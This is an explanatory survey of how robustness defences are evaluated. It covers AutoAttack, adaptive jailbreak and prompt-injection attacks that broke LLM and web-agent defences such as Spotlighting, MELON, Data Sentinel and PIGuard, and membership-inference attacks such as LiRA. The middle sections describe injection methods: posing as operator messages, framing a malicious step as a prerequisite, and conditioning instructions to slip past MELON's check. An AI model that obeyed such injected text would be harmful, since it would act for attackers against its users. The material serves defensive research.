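Building an attack to fit a defence takes skill and time, and readers can't easily tell whether a paper's authors had enough of either. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that anyone can run without adjusting settings.

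Two of the four are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress slows, and continue from the best point found so far. One also replaces the usual measure of error, which has an awkward weakness. If a designer multiplies all of a model's class scores by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, but it becomes so confident that the computed gradient rounds to zero. The replacement is

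−(*z*<sub>*y*</sub> − max<sub>*i*≠*y*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (*z*<sub>(1)</sub> − *z*<sub>(3)</sub>),

where *z*<sub>*y*</sub> is the score of the correct class, and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first being correct, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5.

Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which follows Carlini and colleagues' recommendation to use the most successful attack for each input. The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows why variety helps. Its accuracy was 40% and 32% under the two gradient attacks, 20% under Square Attack, and 79% under FAB, which caused no new errors. Together, the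 four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. For 13 models, it was more than 10 points lower. So a fixed set of attacks, not tailored to any particular defence, was nearly always a better test than the one the designers had run.

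As Croce and Hein say, AutoAttack is only a minimum test. It reduced the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All defence to 18.5%, while the attack built for that defence reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They call this an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", and it applies to AutoAttack too.

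### Why language models are harder to test

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked. He doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model defence.

Part of the difficulty is defining a successful attack. An image classifier either gives the right label or doesn't, but no formula determines whether a language model has given instructions for building a bomb. Testers often measure how likely the model is to start its answer with a phrase of agreement. This is a rough substitute, because a model might agree and then say nothing useful, or help without using the phrase. Searching for an attack is also harder, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a word, so gradients are much less useful.

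Language models have fewer possible inputs than image models, which might make them easier to defend, but Carlini worried that nobody would be able to tell whether it did.

Many designers have fallen back on static test sets. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The new attacks broke all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They presented the work at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

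They used four kinds of search. In each, they repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored them, and used the promising ones to generate the next batch.

- The gradient search estimates which replacement words would help. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable for text and used this one on only one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning search, a language model acts as the attacker. It writes an attack, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacker's weights so that it writes higher-scoring attacks. It also received the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.
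- The evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the better ones. Another model describes how each attempt went and marks it from 1 to 10, because a bare "failed" would give the search nothing to build on. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The score can mislead an automated attacker. One of the defences, StruQ, is meant to stop injected text from making a model output a chosen phrase. When the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the surrounding text, it learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to continue repetitions. This attack scored highly but revealed little about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

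Progress could also come late. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker got uniformly low scores at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that the defence worked.

### How twelve defences failed

The defences belonged to four families, which failed for different reasons.

**Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has forgotten it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Many of its attacks presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to take before it could complete the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't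 help against such attacks, and may even give the assistant a reason to comply. A third defence, RPO, adds a prompt that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. New jailbreaks from the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time.

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers trained models to resist examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks from a fixed test set succeeded 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against the other two. It often disguised its text as a message from the system's operator, which the models hadn't been trained to distrust. Adversarial training has worked better for images when the computer searches for new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed collection.

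Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that use a separate model to look for malicious text. An attacker can search for text that gets past the filter and still manipulates the main model, especially if the filter outputs a confidence score. Many successful injections looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block real notices. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

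Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and the untrusted text, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. The attacker found text that still let the model pass this check but redefined its real task, so that a model asked to judge a message's mood would instead label the message as spam or not spam.

MELON, the other defence based on a secret, runs an assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the assistant has read. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't have been the cause, so MELON flags the text as containing an injection. The attacker isn't supposed to know about the second request. In a test with the model Llama-3.3-70B, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information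 about MELON, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. With full information about the defence, the search soon produced instructions that applied only if the assistant wasn't summarising. Its success rate rose to 95%, so secrecy had stopped at most about a fifth of the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested several of these defences, each on an office assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack in the table is a standard template supplied with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

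| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues say that their figures aren't meant for ranking defences. They mostly followed each defence's own benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. PIGuard had the best result, at 71%, but the assistant completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A filter that blocked everything would score 0% in every column, because the attack success rate doesn't account for lost usefulness.

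The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, are perhaps the best argument against static test sets. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no defence, so a designer could have added a useless defence and reported an attack success rate of 0%. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model. Adding Spotlighting reduced this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, which suggests they gave some protection against this search. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome it, but they didn't test this.

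### People against programs

In 29 scenarios, the competition's participants and the evolutionary search attacked the same combinations of model, defence and task. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants as a group also needed fewer queries than the search.

The comparison favours people, however, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Results varied a lot between runs, so repeating the search would probably have improved its results considerably. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. At most, the results show that a large, motivated crowd did better than one run of a program in 2025,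 not that a typical human tester would.

The competition also shows how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended assistant and only 0.4% against the same assistant with MELON, but some attackers still got through. In another, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers, so the difference presumably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

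Nasr and colleagues recommend using both kinds of attacker. They advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, because they are best placed to know its weak points. They also advise designers to make it easy for other people to try.

### Attacks on assistants that act

An assistant that can use tools gives testers a clearer goal than a chatbot does, because they can check whether it took the forbidden action. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences this way on 100 cases in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. In some cases the injected instruction was to do something harmful, such as making a payment, and in others it was to find private data and send it to the attacker.

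They used gradient searches to find a string of characters that would make the assistant obey the injected instruction, and changed the goal to suit each defence. Against a detector, the string had to do two jobs, so they minimised

*α* *L*<sub>attack</sub> + (1 − *α*) *L*<sub>detect</sub>,

where *L*<sub>attack</sub> is small when the assistant is likely to obey, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is small when the detector is likely to call the text harmless, and *α* sets the balance between them. If the two models split text into different units, the search took turns, one step for each goal. One trained detector had caught 61% of the original injections. It caught 1% of the new ones aimed at one assistant and 10% of those aimed at the other.

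A different defence flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Gradient searches tend to produce gibberish, and the defence caught 65% of the strings from an ordinary search. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a search that builds more natural text one piece at a time, detection fell to 1%. Another defence paraphrases incoming text, which normally destroys a carefully tuned string. They used two strings against it, one to control the assistant and another to make the paraphraser reproduce the first.

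The attacks built for each defence succeeded more than 50% of the time against every one. Against one of the assistants, based on Llama 3, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defence. Zhan and colleagues also tried each attack on defences it wasn't designed for. The attack built for a defence was usually the most effective against it, and by a wide margin for the strongest defences. This is direct evidence that fitting the attack to the defence matters, beyond the benefit of a better search.

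The attackers had white-box access to small models and faced one defence at a time, so the percentages may not carry over to a larger commercial system with several defences. The search optimised only the assistant's first action, and the attacks were much less effective at the second step of stealing data, when the assistant had to send it. A stronger attack would optimise the whole sequence of actions.

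### Web pages that deceive assistants

Some assistants browse the web by looking at screenshots, so attackers can target them through images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on copies of ten real websites, with added pop-ups that looked harmless, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a page run by the attacker or downloaded a file, but the screenshot didn't show its destination.

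They tested ten defences on an assistant that sees only screenshots and eleven on one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack counted as successful if the assistant typed something into the fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the file before any alarm. For the adaptive attack, a language model received a description of the defence and feedback from the defence, and had at most ten rounds to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's background.

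No defence stopped most of the attacks. The average success rate was about 92% for both assistants, roughly what the fixed pages had achieved with no defence. The lowest rate in any of the 21 combinations was 69.8%, for a defence that shows the screenshot-only assistant examples of recognising and refusing suspicious requests. Its examples included refusing to enter a password, and it did best against fake sign-in pages. DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, had the lowest rate for the other assistant, at 74.1%, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

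The adaptive attack changed the results most for SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots. When SnapGuard protected the assistant with the list of buttons, the fixed pages succeeded 15.9% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check for visual complexity, which was triggered by plain borders in the screenshots. SnapGuard had mostly been reacting to the layout, which an attacker can change.

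Most of the other defences had already failed against the fixed pages. WARD, a detector trained to recognise malicious web pages, had stopped every attack from an older benchmark in which the pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. Attacks using the new fixed pages succeeded against WARD between 87% and 92% of the time, before anyone had adapted them. A static test set can therefore show that a defence is weak if the set includes attacks the designers haven't prepared for.

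Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate on those pages fell to 0%. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one assistant and 77% for the other. It seems to have learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious. The 0% was measured on a fixed set of pages, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would handle a new adaptive attack.

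An attacker may not need to query the target assistant. Pages that had worked on the original assistant also worked on two others with the same defences, between 84% and 95% of the time on average. All three were fairly small models and the attack ran for only ten rounds, so these rates are for a low-effort attack and may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Removing the choice from the assistant

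The defences in these tests mostly try to recognise malicious text or get a model to ignore it. Some designers instead have the assistant settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the plan is to open the messages and write a summary, and no message can add a step that forwards the inbox.

Nasr and colleagues left such defences out, including one called CaMeL, because in most of their scenarios the attack would have been certain to fail. However, these defences suit only a limited range of tasks. For example, a user might ask the assistant to do whatever the latest message from a colleague requires, and the assistant can't plan that without reading the message. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on tasks where the plan depends at least partly on what the assistant reads, because those tasks give an attacker something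 to influence.

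## Testing a trained model's privacy: attacks on the most exposed records

The attacks described so far try to change what a model does. Membership inference instead uses a model's answers to guess whether a particular record, such as a hospital patient's, was in its training data. Training reduces a model's error on the records it learns from, so its error is usually smaller on those records than on new ones. In the most basic attack, the attacker submits the patient's record in a single query, measures the error, and guesses "member" if the error is below some threshold.

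The usual measure of error is the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. A low loss may only mean that the case is easy, because any competent model will do well on a typical patient, whether or not that patient's record was in its training data.

### Why average accuracy misleads

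In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the loss attack on a model trained on half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The other half served as non-members. The attack was right about whether an image was a member 60% of the time.

Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses were members, although this is where the attack's guesses of membership should have been most reliable. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, as the attack predicted. So the attack could reliably show that an image was absent from the training data but not that it was present, and in the hospital's case only presence reveals the disease.

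An attack's average accuracy doesn't show how much it exposes particular people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are right 50.05% of the time on average, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless.

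"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends measuring an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 0.1%. The true positive rate is the share of members (records in the training data) that the attack correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. The tester sets the attack's threshold to give the chosen false positive rate, then reports the true positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack on CIFAR-10 had a true positive rate of 0%.

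### The likelihood-ratio attack

A better attack has to account for how easy each record is to predict. Carlini and colleagues do this with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains many "shadow models" to imitate the target model, half of them with the record being tested and half without it. The attacker then checks which group's outputs on that record are closer to the target model's.

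For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability *p* that it gives to the record's correct answer and converts it to

*φ*(*p*) = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

Probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean *μ*<sub>in</sub> and variance *σ*²<sub>in</sub>, and another to the models that didn't. The attacker then queries the target model, converts its answer to *φ*<sub>obs</sub>, and computes

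Λ = N(*φ*<sub>obs</sub>; *μ*<sub>in</sub>, *σ*²<sub>in</sub>) / N(*φ*<sub>obs</sub>; *μ*<sub>out</sub>, *σ*²<sub>out</sub>),

where N is the height of the bell curve at that point. A large Λ is evidence of membership. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no test beats the exact likelihood ratio at a given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces each model to one number and assumes bell curves.

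Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct answer a probability of 95.3% for each of two patients, so that *φ*<sub>obs</sub> = 3 for both. One patient is unusual. Shadow models average 4 on this record if they trained on it and 0 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then

exp( −(3 − 4)²/2 + (3 − 0)²/2 ) = e⁴ ≈ 55,

so the answer is about 55 times as likely if the record was in the training data. The other patient is typical, and shadow models average 3.2 with the record and 3.0 without it. The ratio is now about 0.98, which tells the attacker almost nothing. The loss attack would treat the two patients identically.

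On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier attack found 2.2%. LiRA's average accuracy was 63.8%, about four percentage points higher than the loss attack's, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

LiRA takes a lot of computing because the attacker has to train new shadow models for each new batch of records. An "offline" version takes less. The attacker trains shadow models ahead of time, only without the record, and estimates how often such a model would be as confident as the target. With the same number of shadow models, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack. Even the full attack is practical for small models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models at about six minutes each, which is roughly a day of computing.

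### One exposed person in a large dataset

A true positive rate of 8.4% is still an average over all members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that a person whose record leaks doesn't care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of the others.

A deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame" shows how an average over all records can hide one person's exposure. It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and it reveals nothing about anyone else. If the training data has 25,000 members, an attacker who can identify only that person has a true positive rate of 0.004%, so the defence looks excellent. Adding more people to the dataset would make it look even better, though that person would still be completely exposed.

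Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. This was enough to calculate a separate true positive rate for each image by counting how often LiRA detected it in models trained on it. They set each image's threshold so that LiRA raised a false alarm in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on that image. The true positive rate was 99.9% for the most exposed image, compared with about 4% over the whole set.

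The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, and a boat on land. A model can't learn from other pictures to label these particular people "truck", so if it does, it was almost certainly trained on that image. In a hospital's data, the equivalent might be a patient with a very rare combination of symptoms or a mistake in their record.

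### Canaries as a substitute for 20,000 models

Few designers can train 20,000 models. But measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single record takes thousands of models trained without that record, because on average only one in a thousand of them produces a false alarm.

Aerni and colleagues instead tested 500 canaries, which are records that a tester places in the training data to measure how much the model leaks about them. They trained 64 models, put each canary into a random half of them, and included the other 49,500 images in all of them. They then attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses, about half of them for canaries that the target had not been trained on, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 16 false alarms, which is enough for a usable estimate.

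The canaries have to resemble the most exposed record. Choosing 500 ordinary images at random would have given about 4% again. Even the 500 most exposed images in CIFAR-10 gave only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images came close to the 99.9% measured for the most exposed image.

Canaries can also stop being unusual if too many of them share a pattern. Five hundred pictures of boats on land, for example, would teach the model that boats are often on land. Random wrong labels avoid this because they contain no pattern to learn.

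Fixing the other 49,500 images gives the attacker a lot of knowledge, since the shadow models share nearly all of the target's training data. Aerni and colleagues compared this with the usual setup, in which every image varies, and found that fixing the images didn't exaggerate the leak.

### Five defences and the tests that fitted them

Aerni and colleagues applied this method to five defences that offer no formal guarantee for the finished model. They tuned the defences for privacy where they could and kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88% or more. For each defence, they asked which attack would work best and which records would be most exposed.

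HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA, which depends on those scores, found only 2.1% of members. The researchers switched to a label-only attack, which uses only the model's predicted class. They queried the model with 18 versions of each image, some flipped or shifted by a few pixels, and recorded which ones it classified correctly. A model tends to classify more versions of an image correctly if it was trained on that image. On mislabelled canaries, this attack had a true positive rate of 28.5%.

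RelaxLoss keeps the loss on training images from falling too far by reversing the direction of training whenever the loss drops below a set level. LiRA, without being adapted to this defence, found 2.2% of ordinary members and 74.1% of mislabelled canaries. RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch of images, which may explain why it protected the unusual ones so little.

Researchers have studied the privacy of self-supervised learning, though it isn't really a privacy defence. The model first learns to describe images without labels, by giving similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture. A simple classifier then learns the labels from those descriptions. Mislabelled canaries are useless here because the main part of the model never sees a label. Aerni and colleagues instead used pictures from a different collection, ImageNet, as canaries and measured how similar the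 model's descriptions of two altered copies were. They found 40.6% of canaries with SimCLR, one version of self-supervised learning, and 65.0% with MoCo, another version. Their attack had white-box access to the part of the model that describes images, so an outsider who can only query the finished classifier would do less well.

In data-free distillation, a "teacher" model learns from the private images, and a "student" model learns only from the teacher's outputs for synthetic images. LiRA found 72.2% of mislabelled canaries, though the student had never seen them or their wrong labels. This counts against some researchers' argument that the method protects privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the private ones. Aerni and colleagues didn't establish how the information reached the student, and they tried but failed to build a stronger attack for this defence.

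### Why SELENA's proof didn't protect it

The remaining defence, SELENA, trains 25 teacher models on overlapping parts of the data. A student model then learns from the teachers' answers, but for each image it uses only teachers that didn't train on that image. SELENA's designers proved that these answers reveal nothing about whether the image was in the training data.

The proof covers the teachers' predictions for one image at a time, but the student learns from their predictions for all the images. Suppose the data contains a photo of a bird mislabelled "airplane" and a nearly identical photo correctly labelled "bird". Some of the teachers that label the second photo for the student will have trained on the first, and they may predict "airplane". The student then learns the mistake, and an attacker who sees it can infer that the mislabelled photo was in the data.

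Aerni and colleagues found such pairs in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's designers had thought them unlikely in practice. For their canaries, they made pairs of identical images and mislabelled one image in each pair. LiRA then found 52.7% of the mislabelled images, compared with 13.8% when they had no duplicates. This was close to the maximum possible in this test, because each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When the researchers put the duplicates into every model's training data, the attack was nearly perfect.

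### How the ranking changed

In the table, the usual test runs LiRA on ordinary images, and the fitted test uses the attack and canaries chosen for each defence. The columns for both tests give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The accuracy figures are for the models in the fitted test.

| Defence | Usual test | Fitted test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
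| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

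In the usual test, data-free distillation looked the most private of the five defences and SELENA the least. When measured by exposed canaries, data-free distillation was the second worst and SELENA was in the middle. HAMP and RelaxLoss were almost tied in the usual test, which gave a designer little basis for choosing between them, but RelaxLoss exposed more than twice as many canaries as HAMP.

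DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy, limits each record's influence on every update and then adds noise. Designers of other defences often dismiss it as too inaccurate, but none of the five original evaluations had compared its defence with a version of DP-SGD that reached more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and much less noise. Less noise means a larger ε and a weaker guarantee. A strong guarantee has an ε of about 1, but ε was above 3,000 for their medium-accuracy version and above 100 million for their high-accuracy one. These guarantees were practically worthless, yet the medium-accuracy version exposed about a tenth as many canaries as HAMP and was slightly more accurate.

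This advantage shrinks as accuracy rises. At 91.8% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed 63.2% of canaries, not much better than data-free distillation. SELENA did better than this version of DP-SGD on both measures, although the cap on its test makes its result look better than it is. Aerni and colleagues suggest that a model may have to memorise some rare examples to reach the highest accuracy, in which case no defence could protect those examples without lowering accuracy.

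The low rates for DP-SGD might be higher under a stronger attack, which is the usual weakness of results from simulated attacks. The researchers tried three kinds of canary and reported the worst result, but they used ordinary LiRA because they knew of no better attack on a finished DP-SGD model. They also used only one dataset. The results show that the usual test can be badly wrong, but not that DP-SGD would do best on hospital records.

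### Whether LiRA overstates the danger

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, think that most tests make membership inference look too easy. LiRA works best on models that are overconfident about their training data, which developers have good reasons to prevent anyway. The researchers copied the original LiRA set-up and then added common measures against overfitting, such as altering the training images more heavily. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they started from a model already trained on a large public collection of images. Accuracy on new images rose with each change, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

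They also suggest a warning sign that a designer can compute without running any attack, the ratio of the loss on new data to the loss on the training data. In the original set-up this ratio was 71, although the model was only about six percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. With the measures against overfitting, the ratio fell below 2.

The attacker also needs to know how likely membership was to begin with. Suppose 1% of the people an attacker checks were in the hospital's data, and the attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 people, it correctly flags 100 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000. About half of those it flags were never in the data. In general, if a share *π* of the people are members, the share of flags that are correct is

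*π* · TPR / ( *π* · TPR + (1 − *π*) · FPR ),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

A real attacker can't set the threshold as precisely as most tests do. Testers usually set it with the target model's own scores on known members and non-members, which an outsider wouldn't have. Jebreel and colleagues set it from the shadow models alone and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. For the CIFAR-10 models with measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied a great deal. If 1% of the images were members, only about two thirds of those flagged as members would be members.

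These are good reasons to doubt an attacker who claims to have found a particular person in a dataset. They should reassure the hospital less, because the rates are averages over whole datasets. In the experiment by Aerni and colleagues, the average rate was 4%, but the rate for one image was 99.9%. If a record were that exposed, a flag would be correct about 91% of the time even if only 1% of candidates were members. Measures against overfitting are worth having, but a designer would still need canaries to find out whether they protect unusual patients.

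Designers also can't find the exposed patients by running LiRA once and removing whoever it flags. Jebreel and colleagues found that, at very low false positive rates, the set of flagged records changed a lot when they retrained the models. Ranking the records by their likelihood ratios gave more stable results, though the very top of the ranking still shifted between runs.

### Language models and faulty comparisons

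Large language models are harder to attack. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train these models on enormous datasets and often show them each text only once, so each one may leave little trace. Also, a text that wasn't in the data often shares many phrases with texts that were, which makes it unclear what counts as a "member".

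Yet several papers had reported attacks that worked well. Most researchers couldn't train a large model themselves, so they took an existing one and guessed which texts it had and hadn't trained on. The WikiMIA collection treated Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages about events after the start of 2023 as texts the model hadn't seen. An attack could score well on this collection just by recognising which pages described older events.

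Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this was by building "blind" attacks that did not use a model at all. On WikiMIA, a simple classifier based only on which words a page contained found 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack, which used a model, had found 43.2%. Blind attacks did better than published ones on all eight collections tested.

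More careful matching didn't solve the problem. One collection compared scientific papers from February 2023 with those from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences of this kind in all six collections it tested.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can measure how well any current or future attack of this kind works without a proper sample of texts that could have been in the training data but weren't. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, such as an author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book. Designers can randomly choose which records to leave out before training, as Aerni and colleagues did with their canaries, so the included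 and excluded records differ only by chance.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and ran the membership inference attack LiRA on them. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. When the models saw each text once, as is common in practice, LiRA beat guessing but its AUC stayed below 0.7. LiRA did better when training repeated the texts. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and went through it twice.

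The researchers also checked whether an attacker could get the model to reproduce the texts that LiRA had identified. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data. An attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these. Membership inference and extraction seem to measure different things, so a designer concerned about both should test for each separately.

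Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a better collection for testing attacks on existing models. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, and matched members with non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier then scored 0.50, which is chance level. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One attack with that average compares the model's loss on a text with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between chance and the best attack's average.

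None of this should reassure a hospital that fine-tunes an existing language model, that is, trains it further, on its own notes. Fine-tuning often uses a small dataset and goes through it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that needs no shadow models. It examines the places where a fine-tuned model's best guess for the next word is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the correct word tends to be more likely there than it was in the original model. The attack was tested against GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model, fine-tuned on news articles. Its detection rate was 82.6% when fine-tuning had changed all the model's weights, and 1.5% with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This suggests that the choice of fine-tuning method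 can matter as much as a dedicated defence, although a stronger attack might detect more of the LoRA model's training data.

### Leaks from the tokenizer

Training data can leak through a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces called tokens, before anyone queries the model. Developers often publish the tokenizer. A common method for building one starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. Common words become tokens whatever the exact dataset, but a rare string, such as an unusual product name, becomes a token only if it appears often enough in some source.

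*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) describes an attack that infers whether a tokenizer's training data included text from a particular website. The attack measures the share of the site's text made up of rare tokens and compares it with the share produced by shadow tokenizers built without the site. The paper then tests four defences at vocabularies of up to 200,000 tokens, a size typical of current products.

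One defence removes the tokens that most clearly point to particular sites. It reduced the original attack's AUC from 0.822 to 0.548, close to guessing. But text from a site that relied on a removed token now splits into more tokens and compresses less well. Changing the attack to look for these signs raised its AUC to 0.694.

Removing every token that occurs fewer than 64 times in the training data had a similar result, with an AUC of 0.609 for the original attack and 0.761 for the best adapted one. A cut-off of 256 lowered the adapted attack's AUC to about 0.591 but removed about 115,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary. Randomising the order of merges left the AUC at about 0.71. The researchers had predicted that this would do little, because their attack depends on which tokens exist and not on when they appeared.

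The fourth defence limits how much any one site can contribute. The AUC was 0.523 with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens but 0.725 with 200,000, presumably because a larger vocabulary can include many more rare strings. A designer who had tested only the smaller vocabulary might have concluded that the defence worked.

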